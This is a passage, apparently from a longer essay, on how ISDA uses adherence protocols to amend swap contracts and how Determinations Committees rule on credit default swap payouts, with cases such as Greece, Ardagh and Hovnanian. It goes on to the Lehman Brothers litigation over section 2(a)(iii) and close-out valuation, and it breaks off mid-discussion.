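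The House of Lords upheld the decision in November 1896. According to Australian Contract Law's *Clarke v Dunraven*, Lord Herschell reasoned that the owners had entered the race and promised to obey the rules "to the knowledge of each other", and that this was enough to create an obligation between them. ISDA's public list of letters similarly lets firms see who else has signed.

The protocol may never have needed this precedent. In 1998, ISDA already described a firm that signs as making an offer to its counterparties. Jones Day's *ISDA Notices Hub Protocol* (2025), a legal opinion on a more recent protocol, concludes that the procedure clearly rests on traditional offer and acceptance. The first firm to sign makes an offer to each of its counterparties, and a counterparty accepts by taking the remaining steps itself. The firms also already have a master agreement that expressly allows amendments.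 The yacht owners had no such contract, so their case seems more useful to strangers who want common rules to bind them from the start.

### What 1,139 letters could cover

The EMU Protocol had 1,139 signatories, including McDonald's and Qantas, at a time when ISDA had only 407 members. At least 732 signatories were therefore not members, although some of these were probably subsidiaries of members, since each legal entity had to send its own letter.

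If *n* firms sign, they form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. For 1,139 firms this is 1,139 × 1,138 / 2, or 648,091 pairs. This figure is a ceiling, and the number of contracts that changed was certainly far smaller, because most pairs had no master agreement to amend. McDonald's, for example, had little reason to trade swaps with Qantas. If 300 of a dealer's counterparties signed, the dealer sent one letter instead of negotiating 300 amendments, although its staff still had to check 300 letters for matches.

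The Financial Market Lawyers Group (1998) copied the device within months, announcing a protocol in October 1998 with a similar procedure and a somewhat different list of amendments. ISDA ran a second euro protocol in 2001, before the old currencies disappeared. Under ISDA's *2001 Euro Protocol* (2001), if one firm marks an amendment "Applicable" and the other marks it "Not Applicable", the contract between them stays unchanged on that point. The fee had doubled to $1,000, which ISDA attributed to the cost of drafting, legal opinions and keeping the list up to date.

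### Adhering on different terms

Choosing from a list works when every firm needs the same wording, but less well when a contract has to record facts about a particular firm. This became a problem after the 2008 crisis, when the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, required firms to obtain certain information and assurances from their counterparties.

ISDA responded in August 2012 with questionnaire matching. A firm still adhered to a standard protocol, but it also filled in a questionnaire on an online platform, ISDA Amend. The answers tailored the standard amendment to each trading relationship. A pension fund and a manufacturer could give the same dealer different facts about themselves while all three used the same text. ISDA used the method again for a second CFTC protocol in 2013 and for a protocol on collateral in 2016.

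The 2025 protocol that Jones Day reviewed covers an online hub for sending formal notices, such as a notice that ends all trades after a default. After signing the letter, a firm must also match with each counterparty on the hub and choose whether to use the hub only for updating addresses or for the notices themselves. The contract between two firms does not change until they have matched. Matching gives firms more control but brings back some of the pair-by-pair work that the first protocol avoided.

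More than 25,000 entities signed the CFTC protocols of 2012 and 2013, and ISDA puts the total for all its protocols since 1998 at over 184,000. Its magazine calls the larger figure a number of entities in one place and total adherence in another. It is probably total adherence, in which case a bank that signed ten protocols counts ten times.

### Replacing Libor

The end of Libor, the benchmark in the company's swap, was a harder test. Libor relied on unverified figures from a panel of banks that also traded contracts based on it. When Awrey wrote in 2014, authorities had fined at least ten panel banks about $6.3 billion over the manipulation of Libor and other benchmarks. In July 2016 the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, asked ISDA to write better fallbacks, the rules for what a contract uses when its benchmark is no longer available.

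ISDA (2020) published the resulting protocol on 23 October 2020. If Libor ended, a contract would switch to a replacement such as SONIA (for sterling) or SOFR (for dollars), plus a standard adjustment for the difference between the two rates. Two firms normally agree when ISDA accepts the later of their two letters, but their contract changes on that day or on 25 January 2021, whichever is later. Contracts between early signatories therefore all changed on the same day, the kind of coordination Golden had wanted for the euro.

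Over 12,000 parties had signed by then, according to Linklaters' *ISDA 2020 IBOR Fallbacks Protocol becomes effective*. Firms could also sign later, and ISDA listed 16,355 on 12 February 2026.

Even so, the protocol left out many contracts that mattered to its signatories. The company in the example borrowed $100 million at Libor plus two points and used the swap to fix its cost at 6.5%. If the company and the bank both sign, the protocol changes the swap but not the loan, which may have a different fallback. Suppose the new benchmark is 4.8% under the swap but 5% under the loan. The company then pays its lender 7% and receives only 6.8% from the bank, so the cost it meant to fix rises by $200,000 a year. ISDA's *Development Fallbacks LIBOR Key IBORs FAQs* (2017) had warned of mismatches between a derivative and the loan it hedges.

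The protocol also did not cover cleared trades, in which a clearing house stands between the two sides and guarantees performance. ISDA's *Understanding Benchmarks Factsheet* explains that clearing houses planned to use powers in their own rulebooks to change all their existing trades. They could do this without collecting letters. The protocol also left out the ICE Swap Rate, a benchmark derived from swaps, for which ISDA's *ICE Swap Rate FAQs June 2022 Update* (2022) describes separate amendments. However, the protocol could cover some contracts that did not use ISDA's own forms. JD Supra's *Key date reminder* mentions an annex that extended it to standard agreements for repos and securities lending.

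That left trades where one side had not signed. The two firms could still amend these themselves, but some old contracts would probably have ended up without a workable rate. Brattle's *Understanding IBOR Benchmark Fallbacks* reports that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority required Libor's administrator to keep publishing three US dollar rates for old contracts until 30 September 2024. These rates were synthetic, meaning that a formula replaced the banks' submissions. Although thousands of firms had moved by private agreement, a regulator still had to give the rest more time.

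### Why firms sign

An adherence protocol makes it easier for firms to change their contracts, but it doesn't give them a reason to. GlobalCapital's *ISDA Gives Derivatives Users A Second Chance* reports that a protocol connected with ISDA's 2002 Master Agreement had only 29 signatories when ISDA extended the deadline, compared with about 1,100 for the euro protocol. The legal mechanism was much the same, but no firm could postpone the euro's introduction, while a firm could keep using its 1992 agreement for as long as it liked.

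Regulators can press firms to sign even when a protocol is voluntary. McDermott's *LIBOR Transition* stresses that the Libor protocol was voluntary and that firms could leave their trades unchanged. Yet regulators around the world saw signing as a key part of a firm's preparations, according to JD Supra's *The International Swaps and Derivatives Association, Inc. (ISDA) has launched the ISDA 2020 IBOR Fallbacks Protocol*, and the governor of the Bank of England and the US Federal Reserve Board spoke in its favour. Binding rules backed the CFTC protocols and some later protocols on resolution stays, which are short legal pauses on ending contracts with a failing bank. High adherence in these cases is therefore poor evidence that firms liked the text, since many may have signed because it was the easiest way to satisfy a supervisor.

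Small firms are the least able to object. In 1998 they could choose among five amendments, but Fieldfisher's *The ISDA IBOR Protocol whether and when to adhere* describes the Libor protocol as "all or nothing" across the products it covers. A firm can exclude particular trades only if its counterparty agrees, ideally before the firm signs. A small manufacturer would have to negotiate this with a dealer that may have thousands of other clients on the standard terms and little reason to make an exception. Awrey's concern about the power of core dealers over firms at the edge of the market applies here, even though each small firm has formally consented.

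Some firms let an asset manager sign for them. The Libor protocol lets a manager adhere for all its clients at once without naming each one, but the manager needs authority to bind them. Under the similar procedure of 2025, Jones Day found it "not entirely certain" that a manager who signs before taking on a client had the capacity or intent to sign for that client. Jones Day's solution is to read the letter together with the later document that identifies the client.

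The euro and Libor protocols mostly kept existing contracts working after an outside change. ISDA has also used protocols to change who makes decisions under a contract, most notably in the Big Bang Protocol of 2009, which gave committees drawn mainly from trading firms the power to rule on credit default swaps.

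## The committees that decide when a credit default swap pays out

A credit default swap (CDS) works much like insurance on a borrower's debt. The buyer pays the seller a regular fee. If the borrower suffers a credit event listed in the contract, such as bankruptcy, a failure to pay or certain kinds of restructuring, the seller pays the buyer the amount the debt has lost in value. In an example from Awrey, the contract covers $10 million and the borrower's bonds trade at 70 cents on the dollar after the event, so the seller pays $3 million. Unlike a homeowner with fire insurance, the buyer does not have to own any of the bonds.

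Unlike an interest-rate swap, which pays according to a published number, a CDS pays according to whether something has happened to a third party. In hard cases, whether it has happened depends on how one reads a clause, and the buyer and the seller want opposite answers.

### Why the market needed a single answer

Before 2009, each pair of counterparties had to decide for itself whether a credit default swap paid out. The contract named a calculation agent, usually the dealer that had arranged the trade. A counterparty that disagreed could turn to a third party, typically another dealer. Two identical contracts on the same borrower could therefore have different outcomes.

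This was a particular danger for a dealer with offsetting contracts. Suppose it has sold $10 million of protection to a pension fund and bought the same protection from a hedge fund. If one adjudicator finds a credit event under the pension fund's contract and another finds none under the hedge fund's, the dealer pays out $3 million and collects nothing. A clearing house is in this position on every trade, and it can guarantee both sides only if both contracts always pay together. For this reason, Scott O'Malia, ISDA's chief executive, argues that clearing is incompatible with pair-by-pair settlement. He reports that clearing houses handled 83.1% of US-reported trading in credit indices in the first quarter of 2024, and 48.2% of trading in security-based credit derivatives, which are mostly CDS on single borrowers.

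Payment was a problem too. Most early contracts required the buyer to hand over the borrower's bonds in exchange for their full face value. But by the time the car-parts maker Delphi went bankrupt in 2005, CDS on its debt covered nearly thirteen times the debt's face value, according to Awrey. Buyers competing for scarce bonds could push up the price and so reduce what their own protection was worth. Paying in cash avoided this, but somebody then had to price bonds that hardly traded. ISDA began to hold auctions to set the price, and the first for a single borrower was for Dura Operating Corp in 2006. Each auction had its own protocol and covered only the firms that signed it.

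ISDA's Big Bang Protocol took effect on 8 April 2009. It changed the existing CDS contracts of firms that adhered to it, and a supplement put the same terms into new contracts. Those terms made the auction a standard part of the contract and gave Determinations Committees (DCs) in five regions the power to rule on whether a credit event had occurred. A ruling applies to every CDS on those terms unless the two parties to a contract agree to disregard it. A "Small Bang" protocol extended the system to certain restructurings that July.

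Formally, the committees' power comes from contracts. But regulators wanted CDS to move to clearing houses and supported the change. *Licensing the Gatekeeper?* (2015), a study of the committees, concludes that their power ultimately rests on an implicit delegation from public authorities. Rauterberg and Verstein say something similar about ISDA as a whole.

### From question to ruling

Any party to a relevant trade can ask a committee for a ruling, and since October 2009 it can do so anonymously. The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Proposed Amendments to the ISDA Credit Derivatives Determinations Committee Rules* (2026) show the current procedure alongside proposed changes. A question lapses unless at least one voting member, or two if it is anonymous, agrees to take it up by 5 p.m. on the second business day. The committee's secretary never reveals which members agreed. Questions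 from a clearing house about borrowers whose CDS it clears don't need members' agreement. The committee can also refuse a question that is merely a dispute between two firms.

Under the rules, each committee can have up to ten dealers and five other firms, such as asset managers and hedge funds. Dealers qualify by trading volume. DC Administration Services' *DC Secretary Announces Annual Determinations Committees Outcome* lists smaller committees from 29 April 2026. In most regions, the committee has eight dealers and three non-dealers (Citadel, Elliott and PIMCO). Two clearing houses also have seats on most committees.

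A ruling on whether a credit event has occurred needs at least 80% of the votes, or nine of the eleven firms. The eight dealers are a majority but cannot make a ruling alone, and any three firms can block one.

If neither answer reaches 80%, the question goes to three outside reviewers. Under the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Amendment to Section 4 (External Review)* (2020), any ISDA member can nominate a senior barrister, a judge or someone with at least ten years of relevant experience, and the committee confirms nominees by majority vote. It cannot confirm anyone who has worked for a committee member in the previous three years. Nominees must also disclose conflicts of interest, including any investment in the borrower. The committee needs a unanimous vote to pick reviewers from this pool. If it can't agree, it can exclude people by an 80% vote, and the secretary draws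 reviewers at random from those who remain.

Each side then appoints advocates and submits written arguments. Unless the committee extends the timetable, the reviewers have about twelve business days from the referral to choose the better of the two answers.

After a credit event, the committee decides by simple majority whether to hold an auction, and it also settles which debts count. The auction works roughly as follows:

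1. Dealers each quote a price at which they would buy a set amount of the debt and a price at which they would sell it. An average of these quotes, after some adjustments, gives a starting price.
2. Firms that want to deliver or receive actual debt say so, within the limits of their CDS positions. If they want to sell $200 million and buy $120 million, $80 million is left over.
3. Bidders submit orders for the $80 million. The administrators of the auction fill the highest bids first, and the price of the last bid they need becomes the final price for everyone.

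If the final price is 40 cents on the dollar, the seller of $10 million of protection pays $6 million. A buyer who owns $10 million of the bonds can sell them through the auction for another $4 million and recover their full face value. But because all the contracts settle at the same price, an error in it affects the whole market. Awrey cites a study by Mikhail Chernov and colleagues that found auctions undervalued bonds by an average of 6%. With an error of that size, bonds priced at 40 cents would be worth about 42.6 cents, and the seller of $10 million of protection would have overpaid by about $260,000.

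### Greece in 2012

In early 2012, Greece needed its private creditors to accept much less than it owed them. Most of its bonds were under Greek law, so parliament could alter them. It added collective action clauses, which let a large enough majority of bondholders accept new terms on behalf of everyone. Bondholders had not agreed to these clauses when they bought the bonds.

CDS buyers wanted to know when the Greek debt exchange became a credit event. Greece had presented it as voluntary, and a loss that creditors choose to take does not trigger a CDS. Under the restructuring clause, the change has to bind all holders of the debt. On 1 March, before Greece had used the collective action clauses, the committee for Europe answered no to two questions about the restructuring. On 9 March, after Greece had used the clauses to bind the creditors who held out, the committee decided that a credit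 event had occurred. As Awrey notes, fifteen people at private financial institutions made this decision, although a court, a parliament or Greece's official lenders might have seemed the more obvious choice.

The ruling was a fairly natural reading of the clause, but the payout depended partly on luck. The auction on 19 March set a price of 21.5 cents on the dollar, so $10 million of protection paid $7.85 million. By then Greece had replaced most of its old bonds with smaller amounts of new ones. Buyers could deliver the new bonds, but their price per dollar of face value did not necessarily reflect how much holders of the old bonds had lost. If the new bonds had carried a high interest rate and traded near face value, the CDS would have paid almost nothing, however much creditors had lost. ISDA's 2014 credit definitions addressed this for governments and banks with asset package delivery,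 which lets a buyer deliver everything a holder received for an old bond.

### Ardagh in 2025

Companies still lacked that provision when Ardagh, an Irish packaging manufacturer, restructured its debts. The CDS named Ardagh Packaging Finance as the borrower. On 28 July 2025 the group announced an agreement with holders of 75% of the company's senior secured notes and more than 90% of its unsecured notes, by value. Unsecured noteholders would exchange their notes for shares. The company later asked noteholders for formal consent, and the deal closed on 12 November. On 7 October, when some conditions were still unmet, the committee had received a request to rule on whether a restructuring had already occurred.

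The date probably mattered because the old unsecured notes would disappear when the deal closed, and buyers could not deliver shares instead. A buyer who was proved right only after the closing could therefore still lose out.

The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees (2025) published the votes by name. Bank of America, Barclays, BNP Paribas and Mizuho voted yes. Citadel, Citibank, Deutsche Bank, Elliott, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and PIMCO voted no. The dealers split four to four, and all three non-dealers voted no. The no side won 64% of the vote, which was short of the threshold, so the question went to three English barristers.

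The External Review Panel unanimously chose yes on 15 December. Its *Decision* (2025) depends on one of the three ways a restructuring can occur under ISDA's definitions, which is an agreement between the borrower and enough noteholders "to bind all holders". The yes side first argued that the people who agreed only needed the power to bind the others. The panel rejected this because the other two ways require a change that actually binds everyone, and it saw no reason for this one to be so different.

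The yes side's second argument succeeded. Under English law, a contract can bind a party even if conditions must still be met before anyone has to perform it. Ardagh's noteholders had also accepted in the notes' terms that a sufficient majority could decide for all of them. Once that majority consented, its agreement bound the minority too, even though the company had not yet carried it out.

The no side replied that only minor conditions could be ignored. But the panel counted six versions of its barrister's test for a minor condition, such as being administrative, immaterial or likely to be met. The panel added that a committee would often not know which conditions were outstanding, because companies seldom publish that information.

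The panel accepted that, on its reading, a CDS can pay out over a restructuring that later falls through. It pointed out that a bankruptcy petition counts as a credit event if a court has not dismissed it within 30 days, even if the court dismisses it on day 31.

*Important Guidance On Restructuring Credit Event Triggers Under ISDA Definitions* (Arnold, 2025) estimates that the decision affected about 1,100 contracts with a gross notional amount of more than $3.5 billion. Arnold's firm, Jones Day, represented the yes side. He says the question was the first to go to outside reviewers in almost a decade.

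The review gave the market a reasoned answer, which an ordinary committee vote does not. The barristers had looked at earlier committee decisions on other borrowers but found too little published information to rely on, so the panel had very little past interpretation to use, even after sixteen years of rulings.

The committee also took 69 days from the first request to reach its decision, partly because firms asked the question again as Ardagh released more information. According to Bloomberg's *CDS Panel Quashes Challenge From Arini Over Ardagh’s Auction* (2026), Arini, a fund that had sold protection on Ardagh, then objected to the use of the unsecured notes in the auction because they were going to become shares. Including cheaper debt in an auction generally lowers the auction price, so sellers of protection have to pay more. The committee rejected the objection on 9 January 2026.

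### Hovnanian and defaults made to order

Greece and Ardagh both had difficulty with their debts, but Hovnanian, an American housebuilder, agreed to default when it could afford to pay. GSO, the credit arm of the investment firm Blackstone, had bought CDS protection on Hovnanian and offered it cheap refinancing in late 2017. In return, Hovnanian would skip an interest payment on notes held by one of its subsidiaries. No outside creditor would lose money, but failure to pay was a credit event under the CDS contract, whatever the reason. Hovnanian also issued long-dated notes with a low interest rate, which would trade at a low price and so increase the CDS payout.

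Suppose a lender gives up $20 million by offering a company a cheap loan, then collects $50 million on its CDS when the company defaults as planned. The lender gains $30 million, the company gets its cheap loan, and the sellers of protection pay for both. The lender hasn't broken the CDS contract, and the company isn't a party to it.

Solus, a fund that had sold protection, sued GSO and Hovnanian in January 2018. In April the CFTC warned that manufacturing a credit event might amount to market manipulation. Hovnanian skipped the interest payment on 1 May. GSO and Solus settled at the end of May, and Hovnanian paid it before the grace period ended, so the planned credit event never occurred.

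ISDA responded with the 2019 Narrowly Tailored Credit Event Supplement, which the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *DC Rules* reflected from 27 January 2020. Under the supplement, a missed payment counts as a failure to pay only if it results from, or leads to, a deterioration in the borrower's creditworthiness or financial condition. The restructuring clause already had a similar test, and in the Ardagh case both sides agreed that the company met it.

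The amendment probably rules out a repeat of the Hovnanian scheme. It makes the contract harder to game but more dependent on the committees' judgment, because they now have to assess the cause or effect of a missed payment as well as whether it happened. It also doesn't stop a protection seller from lending a company money to keep it from defaulting.

### Judges with money on the result

Awrey's main objection is that committee members may have a financial stake in the result. The large dealers are counterparties to most CDS and have most of the votes. A dealer's offsetting contracts should leave it indifferent to the result, but its positions on a particular borrower may not balance. If it has sold a net $500 million of protection and the auction price would be 40 cents on the dollar, a decision that the swaps pay out would cost it $300 million. Awrey fears that dealers in this position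 will "vote their book", or support one another's preferred outcome in return for a later favour.

He found few safeguards in the 2014 rules. They included a procedure for outside reviewers to step aside if they had a conflict of interest, but no such procedure for committee members. Members owed no duty of care to the firms their decisions affected and were liable only for gross negligence, fraud or wilful misconduct. ISDA did not monitor compliance, and it had little reason to confront the dealers whose participation gave it money and influence. Other firms could not punish a biased vote by taking their business elsewhere, because they could not see a dealer's positions.

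Customers can normally leave a market with bad judges, but Awrey argues that network effects, path dependence and unequal power together make this hard in the CDS market. Two funds could write a CDS that some other body interprets, but it might pay at a different time from the CDS they use as a hedge, and a clearing house would be unlikely to accept it. They would also need to persuade the dealers to move with them, and the dealers hold most of the seats on the existing committee.

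Awrey cannot show that a dealer has ever voted this way, because the necessary information is private. He relies on the Libor scandal, in which many of the same banks could influence a benchmark that determined what their own contracts paid. A trade association oversaw the benchmark with little enforcement, and market participants relied on it too heavily to abandon it.

The comparison with Libor is convincing about motive but less so about opportunity. A bank could submit a slightly false Libor figure on any day, and nobody checked it. A committee member votes by name on public evidence, and needs several competitors to vote the same way to win a ruling. Three firms can block a ruling, but that only sends the question to outside reviewers. Under the rules Awrey describes, an answer with between 60% and 80% of the committee's votes stands unless the reviewers unanimously prefer the other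 one. In the Ardagh case, the "no" answer got a share in that range and still lost. But a named vote is little help in detecting bias if nobody knows what the voter stands to gain, and the firms that voted on Ardagh did not have to publish their trading positions.

One argument for the committees is that they usually decide quickly. Awrey quotes ISDA's figures from March 2012, when the last ten credit events had taken an average of one day's deliberation in the Americas and three in Europe. Some cases take far longer, and a question about which entity had succeeded Royal Bank of Scotland N.V. took almost 20 months. Members also know the market and its contracts well. GlobalCapital's *ISDA overhaul is grounds for dancing in the street* defended the committees after disputes over the Spanish company Abengoa and the Portuguese bank Novo Banco, arguing that no definition could anticipate every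 change in legislation or government intervention. Someone has to judge the cases that the definitions don't anticipate, and giving one answer for all contracts avoids the conflicting results of the old system.

Defenders also say that members have exposure on both sides. A dealer that has sold protection on one borrower may have bought it on another, so distorting a definition that will come up again could cost it money later. This argument is less reassuring when the dispute is about an unusual fact or when the sum at stake is very large. It also does not obviously apply to hedge funds, which have no particular reason to balance their positions.

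The committees have added one safeguard since Awrey wrote. In 2016 they began requiring member firms to state that they have written policies covering their committee work, though this relies on the firms' own word.

### What the reforms have changed

In late 2023, ISDA commissioned an independent review from Linklaters, a law firm that now also advises the committees. The review proposed several smaller changes rather than an overhaul, and ISDA consulted the market on them in the summer of 2024. IFR's *ISDA proposes independent committee for CDS panels* (2025) reports that more than 70% of respondents supported a separate body to write the committees' rules. ISDA also found broad support for publishing more about decisions and for adding up to three independent members. Ashurst's *ISDA Publishes Charter for CDDC Governance Committee* lists three proposals that failed, including one for independent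 auditors to check how members comply with the rules, which might have helped enforce the 2016 policies.

| Proposal | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| A separate body to write the rules | In force since July 2025 |
| Published reasons for decisions | Draft rule, no adoption announced |
| Arguments from firms outside the committee | Supported in 2024, no rule adopted |
| A target of eight dealers and four non-dealers | Supported in 2024, no rule adopted |
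| Up to three independent members | Supported in 2024, none appointed |
| Independent audits of members' compliance | Failed in 2024 |
| A lower trading threshold for non-dealers | Failed in 2024 |
| A fee on trades to fund the committees | Failed in 2024 |

The separate body is the Credit Derivatives Governance Committee. On 22 July 2025 the DCs handed this committee the power to amend their rules. A change now requires public consultation and 80% support, and it must not affect a live credit event. Nobody can represent a firm on both the Governance Committee and a DC.

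This separates people more than it separates firms. Of the eleven firms with votes on the European committee in 2026, eight also had seats on the Governance Committee that July. Awrey complained that the same insiders write and apply the rules, and these firms now send different employees to do each job.

The Governance Committee has at least considered going further than Linklaters did. In October 2025 it voted to seek a new administrator, on the premise that the process would develop to "generally remove market participant decision making" (Credit Derivatives Governance Committee, 2025). On 4 June 2026, ISDA announced that S&P Global Market Intelligence had been chosen. S&P Global already had a seat on the Governance Committee, although the plan was for a group that excluded infrastructure firms like S&P to write the selection criteria.

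The administrator runs meetings, passes on questions and publishes results, but has no vote. An ISDA subsidiary has done this work since 2018. In Mondo Visione's *ISDA And The Credit Derivatives Governance Committee Select S&P Global* (2026), ISDA's general counsel lists a move towards a decision-making body without market participants among the "agreed structural changes". According to the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding the Appointment of S&P Global Market Intelligence* (2026), however, S&P's appointment does not settle whether any structural change will happen, and each one would still need consultation and a vote. S&P was due to take over in the autumn of 2026, beginning with a new website and better administration.

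Three draft rules were open for comment until 30 May 2026. The first would let questions about widely traded borrowers go to a committee without a member's agreement. The second would have committees explain the key factors behind their decisions, which might have helped the Ardagh panel. These explanations would not attribute views to particular firms, and would omit dissenting opinions unless the voting members unanimously agreed to include them. The third would let a committee change limited procedural rules during a live case, restoring a little of the power it gave up in 2025. The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees still listed all three as drafts in October.

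The Ardagh case has also prompted changes to the contract. In April the Credit Derivatives Governance Committee (2026) supported work on asset package delivery for European companies, with a target date of March 2027. If a buyer could deliver the shares that replaced a note, the exact date of a restructuring would matter much less. In July the Credit Derivatives Governance Committee (2026) asked the DCs to draft a procedure for considering confidential debt documents. Using these documents could improve the DCs' decisions, but other firms would find it harder to check a ruling based on documents they couldn't read.

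Replacing the trading firms with outsiders would remove the conflict that troubles Awrey, but also much of the market knowledge. The Ardagh barristers heard opposing claims about whether CDS should pay out early, as a signal of distress, or wait until a restructuring was nearly certain. They had no data or expert evidence on this and said they could not reach an informed view, so they decided the case mostly on the wording.

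## The Lehman Brothers cases and the role of courts and arbitrators

The Ardagh barristers could settle a question for the whole CDS market because firms had agreed in their contracts to accept the barristers' answer. The master agreement has no such panel. If two parties disagree about what the agreement means, or about who owes what after a default, they have to negotiate, arbitrate or go to court.

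ISDA's founders had hoped that dealers' quotations would leave a judge little to decide, and for a long time this seemed to work. Biggins, in *'Targeted Touchdown' and 'Partial Liftoff'*, describes litigation as traditionally rare for a market of this size. But the plan depended on the solvent party terminating after a default and on other dealers being willing to quote. Neither was certain when Lehman Brothers, a large dealer with companies in several countries under different insolvency laws, collapsed in September 2008.

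### Firth Rixson stops paying

*In the Matter of Lehman Brothers International (Europe) (in administration)* (Hildyard, 2022), a High Court judgment from a late stage of the best-known dispute, describes how the dispute began. Firth Rixson, a group that makes forged metal parts for aircraft engines, had two interest-rate swaps with Lehman Brothers International (Europe), or LBIE. On one, it paid a fixed 5.555% on £95 million and received three-month Libor. On the other, it paid 4.3655% on $650 million and received dollar Libor. Both ran until 20 December 2010, with quarterly payments.

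LBIE entered administration, an English insolvency procedure, on 15 September 2008. This was an event of default, and the vast majority of LBIE's counterparties terminated their trades, but Firth Rixson did not. Interest rates fell steeply over the next few months, so Firth Rixson owed money on both swaps. With Libor at 1%, for example, it would have owed about £1.08 million a quarter on the sterling swap alone. If it had terminated, it would have had to pay for all its expected future losses at once.

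One of Lehman's counterparties kept its swaps in place but paid nothing, citing section 2(a)(iii) of the ISDA Master Agreement, under which a party owes a payment only if the other side is not in default. By the end of 2010 it was withholding £8.1 million and $53.6 million.

LBIE couldn't end the standoff itself, because only the non-defaulting party may terminate the swaps after an event of default. Firth Rixson therefore had something like a free option. It could terminate and claim the gain if rates rose enough to make the swaps valuable to it, and keep waiting if they stayed low. Hildyard thinks it probably expected the administration to end in LBIE's dissolution, which would have left it with nobody to pay.

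### How long can a debt stay suspended?

LBIE's administrators argued that a party could withhold payment only for a reasonable time, or at most until the swap's term ended. Another counterparty, KP Germany Zweite, argued instead that if a default was continuing on the due date, the obligation to pay never arose, so nothing could revive it later.

Mr Justice Briggs rejected both arguments in December 2010. He held that a default suspended the obligation to pay, and that the obligation ended if the default lasted until the swap's final date, so a company that withheld payment until then could keep the money.

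The Court of Appeal's *Lomas and Others v JFB Firth Rixson Inc. and Others* (2012) covered this case and three related ones. The judges agreed with Briggs that the contract contained no "reasonable time" limit, but they overruled him on what happened at the end of the swap. They held that the condition had "no terminus, either by way of extinction or revival". Firth Rixson could withhold payment for as long as LBIE remained in default, even for ever, but would have to pay if LBIE ever cured the default.

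The wording of the agreement supports this well. According to ISDA's *Written Submissions on Behalf of the International Swaps and Derivatives Association, Inc*, both valuation methods in the 1992 version expressly count sums that a party would have had to pay but for section 2(a)(iii). It would be odd to include those sums in the final calculation if they had already ceased to exist.

This affected netting too. Suppose a solvent firm has two trades with a bankrupt one. The first ended last month, and the firm is withholding the $2 million it owes on it. The second is still running and is worth $3 million to the firm. If both trades count at close-out, the firm can claim $1 million. If the finished trade is excluded, the firm can claim $3 million and never has to pay the $2 million. Mr Justice Flaux had excluded finished trades in one of the other cases, a freight derivatives dispute between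 Pioneer Freight Futures and Cosco, but the Court of Appeal overruled him as well.

The ruling is easier to defend as a reading of the contract than as policy. The usual reason for the condition is that a solvent firm shouldn't have to keep paying a counterparty that may be unable to pay it back. Once the swaps had expired, however, LBIE had no future payments left to make. Indefinite withholding also closely resembles First Method, an option in the 1992 agreement under which a defaulting party never received a close-out payment, however much its trades had gained. ISDA removed that option in 2002. The best argument for the ruling is that the contract sets no time limit, and if judges invented a reasonable one, nobody could know in advance how long it would be.

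Then LBIE turned out to be solvent. Its administrators paid every creditor's claim in full or set aside the money to do so, and in June 2020 they still held about £493 million, most of it as a reserve. They planned to hand the company back to its directors and collect from Firth Rixson.

Firth Rixson replied that LBIE could never cure its default, because a 2018 arrangement with LBIE's creditors and a permanent American injunction enforcing it would continue after the administration ended. In October 2022, Hildyard ruled against Firth Rixson. Norton Rose Fulbright's *ISDA Master Agreements* explains that the payment obligations would revive when LBIE left administration as a solvent company.

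LBIE had also missed two payments in 2008, totalling about £206,000. According to R3's *Re Lehman Brothers International (Europe) (in administration)* (2022), that default was no longer continuing from December 2009, because English insolvency rules set off what the two sides owed each other. Reaching this point had taken fourteen years, largely because of one condition in a standard contract.

### Metavante in New York

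An American court ruled differently on the same clause. Metavante, a payments technology company, had an interest-rate swap with Lehman Brothers Special Financing, one of the group's American companies. Metavante also stopped paying without terminating, as falling rates made the swap a losing one for it. In September 2009, Judge James Peck of the New York bankruptcy court ordered Metavante to pay.

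Peck relied more on the US Bankruptcy Code than on the contract. American law generally stops a counterparty from ending a contract or refusing to perform it because the other firm has gone bankrupt. Derivatives have an exemption, known as a safe harbour, which lets the solvent party terminate its trades and net them. Peck held that this exemption did not allow a party to leave a swap in place and withhold payment. He also held that Metavante had waited too long to use the termination right that the bankruptcy gave it, since it had done nothing for about a year while it watched the market.

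English law has a related rule, the anti-deprivation principle, which restricts contracts that take assets away from a company because it has become insolvent. In a case between Lehman Brothers Special Financing and the broadcaster Carlton, decided together with *Lomas*, the Court of Appeal held that section 2(a)(iii) did not break this rule. ISDA's statement on the judgment (2012) adds that the court also rejected a challenge to the clause based on the equal treatment of creditors. The two courts therefore disagreed mainly about how far insolvency law would let the clause operate, and less about what it meant.

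Under the English approach, a company that owed money on a swap could wait to see whether rates recovered, while under Peck's it had to terminate fairly promptly or keep paying. Metavante appealed but settled before a higher court ruled, so the decision was never tested on appeal as *Lomas* was. JD Supra's *UK Judgment Validates ISDA Master Agreement* treats *Lomas* as settling the matter for contracts under English law, while parties to New York contracts could use only its reasoning.

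Reed Smith's *Section 2(a)(iii) the suspense continues* (2012) notes that changes to the clause were already under discussion when the Court of Appeal ruled. In June 2014, ISDA published an optional amendment that puts a time limit on withholding. If the defaulting party gives notice, the other party can then rely on that default for only 90 days, unless the two have agreed on a different period.

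ISDA did not change the printed text, so the amendment helps only firms that adopt it, and those that did nothing kept the old rule. A dealer and a client might both accept a limit when they sign, since neither knows which of them will fail. But a firm that expects to be the solvent party has less reason to give up an advantage, and after a default it is too late to ask for the amendment.

### A valuation dispute that took thirteen years

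AG Financial Products, part of the bond insurer Assured Guaranty, had sold LBIE credit protection, much of it on securities backed by mortgages and corporate loans. After LBIE defaulted, AG terminated 28 of these trades in July 2009. Unlike Firth Rixson, which avoided the close-out calculation, AG carried it out, but a court still had to review the result.

Under the 1992 agreement, AG Financial first had to try Market Quotation. It held an auction, but no dealer bid, so it used Loss instead. Loss was its own estimate, which it had to make reasonably and in good faith.

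AG Financial concluded that LBIE owed it about $25 million. LBIE sued in New York in 2011 and claimed that AG Financial owed LBIE about $1.4 billion.

Two parties can reach such different figures if they measure different things. Market prices for these securities had collapsed by 2009, which made insurance against their default look very valuable to LBIE. AG Financial instead used its own model to forecast how much it would have had to pay out if the trades had run to the end, and compared this with the fees it would have collected.

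Suppose a contract insures $100 million of bonds. If the bonds trade at 60 cents on the dollar because buyers are scarce, the protection might be worth around $40 million at market prices. If the seller expects only $2 million of losses on the bonds by maturity and $3 million in future fees, it will value the same contract at $1 million in its own favour. The seller's figure is attractive to someone who can hold the contract to the end, but a buyer that needs replacement protection today can't get it at that price.

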